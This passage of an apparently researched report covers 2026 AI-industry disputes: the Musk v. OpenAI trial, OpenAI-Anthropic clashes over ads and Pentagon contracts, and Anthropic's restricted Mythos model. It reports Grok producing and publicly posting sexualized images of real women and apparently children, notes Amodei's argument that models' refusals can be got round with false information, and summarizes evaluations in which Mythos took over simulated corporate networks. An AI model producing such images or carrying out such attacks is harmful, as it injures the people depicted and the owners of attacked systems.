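Sacks had interests as well. The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and Anthropic had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July. Sacks was also a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in November that White House ethics waivers had let him keep stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

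## Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, January to May 2026

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he and Altman each accused the other of wanting money and control, and both had to testify under oath. Huang and Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win control or favourable rules, but nobody had to answer those accusations under oath.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, less than a year after he formed xAI. Fortune (2024) reported that he alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, and that he wanted an order to stop anyone, including Microsoft, from benefiting from OpenAI's technology. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that the claims would probably fail, but that Musk might mainly want to put his own account of OpenAI's origins on the record.

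Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court in August. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His two main remaining claims were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

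Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. His damages expert attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to his contributions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). In January 2026 Musk sought up to $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had given. By the trial he was seeking about $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

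Musk asked for the money to go to charity, which removed one selfish reason for suing. But the other remedies would still have crippled a competitor of xAI. *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the possible outcome "catastrophic" for OpenAI. xAI might have gained much less than OpenAI lost. Ostrovsky reports that downloads of Grok fell by 60 percent between January and May 2026 and that fewer than 1 percent of its users paid for it. Many of OpenAI's customers would therefore presumably have gone to Google or Anthropic.

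Musk had also tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025, when he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled it. OpenAI's board refused. Shortly before the offer, Musk texted Zuckerberg to ask whether he would join a bid, according to SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026). The two men had quarreled in 2017 but now had a competitor in common, and in December 2024 Zuckerberg had texted Musk about Meta's letter to California's attorney general.

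The offer could have served Musk even if he expected a refusal. OpenAI's for-profit arm was planning to pay the nonprofit to give up control, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to pay less. A higher payment would have raised a rival's costs, in Salop and Scheffman's sense, but it would also have made the nonprofit richer, as Musk said he wanted.

### Nine deaths and fifty crashes

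Musk posted his warning linking ChatGPT to nine deaths, some of them suicides, on 20 January 2026, three months before the trial. According to Newsmax, Altman called the claim misleading and wrote that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now complained that it was too relaxed. Altman also cited the 50 Autopilot deaths. He said he had ridden in a car using Autopilot only once, but he questioned whether it had been safe enough to release.

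Musk was repeating both numbers from another X user. They are plausible as a count of allegations, since at least five families had by then sued OpenAI in California over suicides, and another suit blamed ChatGPT for a murder and suicide in Connecticut. But no jury had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

Altman introduced his own figure with the word "apparently". Public tallies of reported deaths in Autopilot crashes had passed 50. The US road safety regulator gave a lower figure when it closed an investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. A court finding supported Altman's claim for at least one death. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

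Neither count measures how dangerous the product is. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 70,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI was reporting in late 2025 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT may have pushed some of them towards suicide and talked others out of it. The nine deaths include only cases in which someone found the conversations and made them public, so the true number could be much higher. ChatGPT could also have saved more people than it harmed.

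The same problem affects the Autopilot figure. About 1.2 people die in American traffic for every 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving would produce 50 deaths in roughly four billion miles. To judge Autopilot, an outsider would need to know how many miles people had driven with it and compare them with ordinary driving in similar conditions, because people use Autopilot mostly on large roads, where driving is safer than average. Even with accurate death rates for both products, nobody could rank a chatbot against a driver-assistance system without deciding how to weigh their benefits.

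### Musk's claim that Grok is safer

In his September 2025 deposition, Musk called ChatGPT unsafe, linked it to users' deaths and claimed that his own chatbot, Grok, had a cleaner record, according to The Hans India's *Musk Claims Grok Is Safer Than ChatGPT*. But ChatGPT had far more users. If Grok had one-twentieth as many and was equally dangerous, nine deaths linked to ChatGPT would correspond to fewer than one linked to Grok, so an absence of known deaths would not be evidence that Grok was safer.

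Musk gave the deposition two months after Grok praised Hitler. By the time the deposition became public in February 2026, Grok had caused a larger scandal. Since late December, X users had been asking it to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing, and Grok had posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these figures on a sample of 20,000 images. Using a different method, The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days.

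In January xAI restricted the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations that month, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations also sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas.

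The evidence that Grok did harm here is better than in most of the ChatGPT cases, because Grok posted the images publicly. A suicide is far worse than a fake image, but its causes are much harder to establish. People could defend Musk's claim that Grok was safer only if they counted deaths and ignored other harms.

CNBC reported on 6 April, three weeks before the trial, that OpenAI had also described its competitors as careless about safety, in letters asking two state attorneys general to investigate Musk. An investigation would have burdened Musk, who was both suing OpenAI and competing with it through xAI. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades from December 2025 support the charge against xAI but not against Anthropic.

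### What the judge let the jury hear

The case was tried in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in Oakland, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. The jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision. Musk had asked her to exclude evidence about xAI's business, Grok and the 2025 bid. She refused most of the request, writing that "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She also allowed evidence about his political activities where it concerned attempts to use political power against competitors.

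OpenAI tried to exclude testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist Musk had hired as an expert on AI safety. Russell planned to give four opinions: that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks without further progress in controlling it, that companies have strong incentives to build it despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic. The judge allowed the first three and barred the fourth. Russell's report had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without adopting them, and the judge considered those estimates unsupported and likely to prejudice the jury.

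Her ruling was about the basis for Russell's opinion and its fairness to the defendants. She did not find that the danger was imaginary. OpenAI had also objected that Russell offered no opinion on its specific safety practices. The judge let him testify anyway, because his evidence could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. But because he offered no opinion on those practices, Musk's safety expert would not tell the jury whether OpenAI was more dangerous than xAI or anyone else.

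On 30 April Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked the judge to reconsider, saying that everyone could die because of AI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that she acknowledged there were risks but replied, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and said a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also pointed out that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company in the "exact same space", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The jury was not in the room for this exchange, but it did hear Musk predict that AI would be smarter than any human within a year. He also kept mentioning the killer robots of the *Terminator* films until the judge told him the jurors had understood.

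Russell testified the following week, at $5,000 an hour. He described dangers including discrimination, misinformation and psychosis in chatbot users, and said that the "winner take all" struggle to build artificial general intelligence was itself a threat to humanity. This supported Musk's complaint about OpenAI's race to build it, but applied equally to xAI.

### Musk and Altman testify

Musk testified for three days. He said that Altman "stole a charity" and was endangering the world by racing towards powerful AI, according to Semafor's *Musk condemns Altman for speeding towards powerful AI* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports him saying that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. SpaceX, which owned xAI by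 then, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and this restricted what he could say about the business. He therefore did not have to explain why his rule should not apply to him.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, tried to show that Musk worried about AI most when someone else was in charge of it. He did not argue that AI was harmless. It helped Savitt that a 2018 email had told Musk about a proposed corporate structure through which OpenAI would raise $10 billion, SFist reports. Musk testified that he had not read the fine print, and Savitt replied that the document was four pages long. The 2018 email and the founders' emails from 2017, in which Musk asked for initial control of a for-profit OpenAI, make it hard to believe that he objected to profit on principle.

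Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk said, "Why would it be a card?" The term may have confused Musk, because Savitt was using an informal name for a system card, and xAI calls its own version a model card. But Musk could have named a particular fault in OpenAI's tests or safeguards, and he instead made a general argument about profit.

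Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed reliable procedures before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her testimony is credible because she criticized her former employer precisely, did not exaggerate the harm, and made a concession to each side.

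The judge also admitted into evidence a photograph of a golden statue of a donkey's backside. Years earlier, Musk had called an OpenAI intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety at a company meeting. Amodei, then leading a safety team at OpenAI, helped award Achiam the statue as a trophy, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. One insult is weak evidence of Musk's convictions, but he made it before he had a competing company, and it does not fit his account of himself as the person at OpenAI who cared most about safety.

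Musk made his most awkward admission when Savitt asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He answered "partly" and added that AI companies generally did this. Ostrovsky found no indication that other leading Western laboratories did, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said it would be "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trained on competitors' outputs. xAI had therefore used a product Musk called unsafe to help build the one he called safer. His answer also gives some support to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's claim that American companies distil too, at least in the case of xAI.

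Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he said Musk had even wanted his children to inherit control. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former colleagues to attack Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had testified by video that Altman deceived senior leaders and created chaos, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

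Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman had told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he did not mention that he could profit from its decisions through other companies. Brockman had a more direct interest. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. These interests gave OpenAI's leaders as much reason to defend its shift to a commercial business as Musk had to attack it.

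### What the verdict decided

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding that day and dismissed his claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on the court filings, the verdict form required jurors to stop if they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore never answered the questions that had attracted most of the attention.

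| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Did Musk wait too long to sue over the charitable trust? | Yes |
| Did he wait too long to sue over unjust enrichment? | Yes |
| Did Altman and Brockman betray a charitable trust? | Not decided |
| Did they enrich themselves unjustly? | Not decided |
| Did Microsoft help them? | Not decided; the judge dismissed the claim |
| Did Musk's own conduct disqualify him? | Not decided |
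| Is OpenAI's technology unsafe? | Not before the jury |

The question about Musk's conduct came from "unclean hands", one of OpenAI's legal defences. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* confirms that the jurors did not reach this defence. A ruling on it could have given outsiders some evidence of whether he was acting as a donor or as a competitor.

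Both sides overstated the result. Savitt said the jury had confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had made no such finding. Musk correctly said that the court had not ruled on the merits and had relied on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). But he also said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, which the court had not found.

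The dates provide some indirect evidence about Musk's motives. The jury found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives as August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk did not sue until 2024, after he had founded xAI. If the commercial turn had outraged him as a donor, one might expect him to have sued sooner. Musk said he concluded only in 2023, the year Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. The jury evidently did not accept that this made his suit timely, but people delay suing for many reasons, including hope that a former friend will change course.

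### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would find it difficult, because the question of when he should have sued was one of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict itself may not help OpenAI much on appeal, because it was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*).

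Musk could not appeal immediately because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Mondaq, which cites filings up to 10 August 2026, reports that she had not yet done so and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI did file an appeal that summer, but in a separate case in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A San Francisco judge had dismissed that case in June because xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

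The unresolved claims in the main lawsuit are explicitly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has countersued, alleging unfair competition and interference with its business. Musk and xAI deny those allegations. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

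## OpenAI and Anthropic accuse each other, December 2025 to July 2026

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in polite terms. By December they were competing for the same business customers and investors, and their leaders had begun to criticize each other in public, at first without naming each other.

Anthropic's revenue was catching up fast with OpenAI's. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported that Amodei expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $8 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025, up from $1 billion in 2024, while OpenAI expected an annual rate of more than $20 billion. By early March 2026, Anthropic's annual rate was about $19 billion, and about 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Most of ChatGPT's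 users, by contrast, paid nothing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers for a listing that might come in 2026.

A reputation for safety was worth money to Anthropic, because businesses give confidential data to their AI suppliers and are held responsible if something goes wrong. The company was already advertising on that basis in May 2025, when it put up billboards in San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Many people took the second as a reference to OpenAI's board, which had briefly removed Altman in November 2023, according to *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026).

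### Amodei criticizes a competitor's spending

On 3 December 2025 Amodei told a New York Times conference that "there are some players who are YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks, from "you only live once". He refused to say whom he meant, but the reporter for Sources thought he obviously meant OpenAI.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) confirms that Amodei's remark was about money, though out of context it sounds like a comment on AI safety. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit to its computing power for 2027 before it knows what it will earn that year. If it buys too little it loses customers, and if it buys too much it may go bankrupt. Amodei repeated the criticism in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that nothing could save Anthropic if it bought $1 trillion of computing power and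 its revenue came to only $800 billion.

The argument is sound, and he applied it to himself. He also admitted that Anthropic had made some "circular" deals, in which a chip supplier invests in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's chips. But he presented Anthropic's business customers as a steadier source of income than consumers, which was a useful message for investors while his lawyers were preparing a stock market listing. It is too early to say whether he was right about OpenAI, because the revenue targets he called dangerous were for 2027 and 2028.

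### The Super Bowl commercials

OpenAI confirmed on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT's free tier and its low-cost Go tier, PPC Land reported. On 4 February Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and released four commercials, with the headlines "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". In one, a man asks a chatbot how to talk to his mother, and the chatbot turns its advice into a pitch for a dating site that matches young men with older women. Anthropic bought Super Bowl airtime for two of the commercials.

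Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and said OpenAI would never run advertisements like that because its users would reject them. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), he also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people, and OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a television interviewer that the campaign was not about OpenAI or any other company. Her claim is hard to believe because OpenAI had announced its advertising plans less than three weeks earlier.

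Altman was right that the commercials did not depict what OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had said it would put labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and would not let them influence those answers, whereas the commercials show a chatbot working a pitch into its advice. But OpenAI did plan to choose advertisements partly by what the user was discussing, and many people discuss very private things with chatbots.

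Anthropic made a more careful case in a blog post, *Claude is a space to think*. It argued that even separate advertisements give a company a reason to keep people chatting longer than they need to, and that advertising tends to spread through a product once the company depends on the revenue. Unlike Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, the post also acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently and that Anthropic might change its mind, in which case it promised to explain why.

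The promise also cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI. Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses, while OpenAI had to cover the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT for free. Altman replied that OpenAI wanted to reach people who could not afford subscriptions. His reply was self-interested but also a reasonable defence of advertising.

Marketing experts thought the campaign worked. The marketing professor Scott Galloway said it succeeded because many people use chatbots as therapists. He also said Altman was wrong to write a long reply, because a market leader should not draw attention to a smaller competitor (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin*). The experts gave these opinions the day after the game, without sales figures.

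### The Pentagon memo

At the end of February the two companies had a more serious dispute, over contracts with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted that the contract allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February the administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from federal systems and designate it a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

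That day Amodei wrote a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's more than 2,000 employees. The Information published it on 4 March. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a user can get around a model's refusals by giving it false information, because the model cannot verify whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. He also pointed out that the requirement for human involvement in firing weapons was a department policy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could change on his own.

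Much of the memo was about the character of Altman and OpenAI's employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also accused Altman of giving Trump "dictator-style praise" and described OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch". Some people who had sympathized with Anthropic objected because many of those employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

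Amodei apologized for the memo's tone on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", that he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, and that it was now out of date. He did not say which of its claims he no longer believed.

OpenAI had already defended its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal. It said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could operate its own filters, and OpenAI engineers with security clearance would be involved. OpenAI also accused other laboratories of weakening their models' safeguards for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. Amodei thought technical safeguards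 like OpenAI's were easy to fool, while OpenAI thought written rules like Anthropic's were hard to enforce. Both criticisms are plausible, and Amodei's applies to Claude as much as to ChatGPT.

OpenAI published parts of the contract, so outsiders could check some of this. The first version barred the department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. That supports Amodei's worry, because the restriction seems to weaken if the department loosens its policy. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, and the contract did cite the main weapons directive by date.

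OpenAI soon gave some support to its critics' concerns about surveillance. On 2 March it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including through commercially purchased data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Lawyers still worried that words such as "intentionally" would permit surveillance that the government described as incidental. *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, called OpenAI's claim about surveillance misleading "at best". The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof that its red lines would hold.

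Amodei was therefore right that the first agreement had gaps, but the gaps do not show that Altman lied. Altman may have believed that existing law gave enough protection, or he may have hurried.

Amodei's memo to staff is better evidence of what he believed than a commercial is. But it was not entirely private, since anything sent to 2,000 people may leak. He also wrote that he wanted to stop OpenAI's employees from accepting Altman's account, and employees who stopped trusting Altman might have gone to work for Anthropic.

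Amodei's refusal of the contract is stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote. The State Department and other agencies began replacing Claude with OpenAI's products, and some of Anthropic's investors were frustrated with how he had negotiated. Publicity from the refusal also helped Claude reach first place among free downloads in Apple's App Store, but Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused.

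### Mythos and the bomb shelter

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. More than 40 other organizations got access.

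Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start. Attackers with the same model could find the same flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous requests. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first and eventually offer ordinary customers models as capable as Mythos. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

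Altman responded two weeks later on the podcast Core Memory. He called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you choose them as a customer. According to index.vn, he said some people had long wanted "to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group of people", and that fear was an effective way to justify it. Huang had accused Amodei of much the same thing the previous June.

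The price in the joke was misleading. As Platformer reported, the $100 million was the value of usage credits Anthropic was giving to participants, and Anthropic was donating another $4 million to open-source security. Free credits can also be a way to win customers, since participants would have to pay once the credits ran out.

The joke obscured Altman's concessions. HotNews.ro's fuller account, *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, reports that he accepted some of the safety concerns as legitimate and said OpenAI would also have very dangerous models that it would need to release in different ways. He expected OpenAI to lean towards wider releases. After a recent attack on his home, he also said that the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI "doesn't help". HotNews.ro does not link the attacker to anything Anthropic had said.

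Altman's charge combines a factual claim about Mythos, a judgement about who should have had access to it, and a claim about what Anthropic gained. The publicity could have helped Anthropic's business even if the danger was real and the restriction was wise.

### What Mythos could do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, tested Mythos and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of task it used was "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

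The other tests were simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute built a corporate network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed in a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

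In only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent could plausibly have succeeded three times. But an attacker may need only one success, and if each attempt has a 30 percent chance, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 83 percent of the time.

Real networks would be harder to attack, however, because the simulated ones had no defenders watching for intruders and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

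In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Defenders' findings also support Anthropic, though most of the figures come from Anthropic. Its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026) relays the company's results that Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that security firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they checked. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. These fixes are good evidence because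 Mozilla had no reason to patch flaws that did not exist.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The institute's tests don't fully refute this, because they measured how well models carried out attacks, and a model could be best at that without being best at finding flaws in source code. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. That complaint was fair, although a company can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers.

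There is strong evidence from outside Anthropic that Mythos could carry out long attacks on weak networks, so the company had not invented the danger. The evidence that Mythos was much better than competing models is weaker, and any lead it had was shrinking.

### Whether Anthropic was right to restrict it

The case for restricting Mythos depends on how quickly people can fix the software flaws it finds. Schneier noted that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and Anthropic said that checking and patching had become the bottleneck.

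Slow repairs strengthen the case against an immediate general release, because attackers could have searched for the same flaws while most were still open. They also make the restriction less useful, since a head start protects only those who use it to fix things. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the trade-off reasonable in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. He found the risks credible and was willing to wait so that trusted teams could work on them first.

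The head start was bound to be short because AI's cyber abilities were growing so quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its ordinary customers in April, with safeguards against misuse.

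OpenAI was restricting models as well. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement and a week before Altman's podcast appeared, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security-related requests, to vetted defenders only. At the end of the month Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to people defending critical systems. He had therefore criticized Anthropic for choosing its customers while OpenAI was doing the same with its own most permissive cyber models.

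OpenAI restricted special versions while selling the underlying models to everyone, and it planned to admit thousands of individual defenders. Anthropic withheld the whole model and favoured large organizations. A small software company or a volunteer maintaining an open-source program therefore had a better chance of getting help from OpenAI. This gives some support to Altman's complaint about concentrating AI in few hands, but the companies disagreed about how widely to share a dangerous tool, and both accepted that they should not give it to everyone.

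Anthropic ended up closer to OpenAI's approach. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, two months after the announcement, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site. The two-month gap fits both a trusting view, that Anthropic waited until it had safeguards, as it had said it would, and a distrustful one, that it held a well-publicized launch and then sold the product.

### Whether the fear helped sales

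Mythos brought Anthropic good publicity. The company had said publicly that the model was powerful enough to alarm governments, and several of the largest technology companies had joined a project built around it. The businesses Anthropic most wanted as customers also had the most to fear from hackers. Schneier complained that so many journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically that the model's superiority had become common wisdom.

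The publicity's effect on sales is harder to establish. Anthropic's annualized revenue had already risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks before early March, so growth after April is not evidence that the warning increased sales. Anthropic also gave up revenue by keeping its best model off general sale. The loss may have been small, because a model that size is expensive to run and Anthropic's shortage of computing power would have limited sales anyway.

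Altman's charge also applies to his own company. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that he had used such language for years. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he told senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had a fast-growing product to sell at the time. If those warnings were sincere, he had little reason to assume that Anthropic's were not. Critics had made the same charge against OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei still worked there.

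### The "hard questions" film

In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. According to Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, it implied that the technology could kill everyone. The commercial is better evidence for Altman's charge than the Mythos announcement, because Anthropic had to explain why it was withholding Mythos but did not have to raise the possibility of extinction in an advertisement. By presenting Anthropic as the company honest enough to ask such questions, the commercial used fear of AI to promote the company.

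Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. A company that believed in the danger might still make the film, both to get the public to think about the risk and because a cheerful commercial would look dishonest if things went badly. Amodei made a similar argument in August, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He doubted that a glitzy, positive campaign would win back the public's trust. He wrote that people had heard often enough that AI would cure cancer, and that "actually curing cancer" would persuade them. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

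Altman mocked the film and complained that Anthropic was silently giving users a weaker model than they expected. If true, this was a good reason to doubt a company that advertised its candour. It was also much easier to check than the charge of fear-based marketing, because customers could compare answers over time and Anthropic could publish its rules for switching models. But the complaint had no bearing on whether AI might kill people, and Altman was competing for those customers. Two months later, he agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on access for independent evaluators.

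## Leaders warn about their own models and are accused of ulterior motives, July to December 2026

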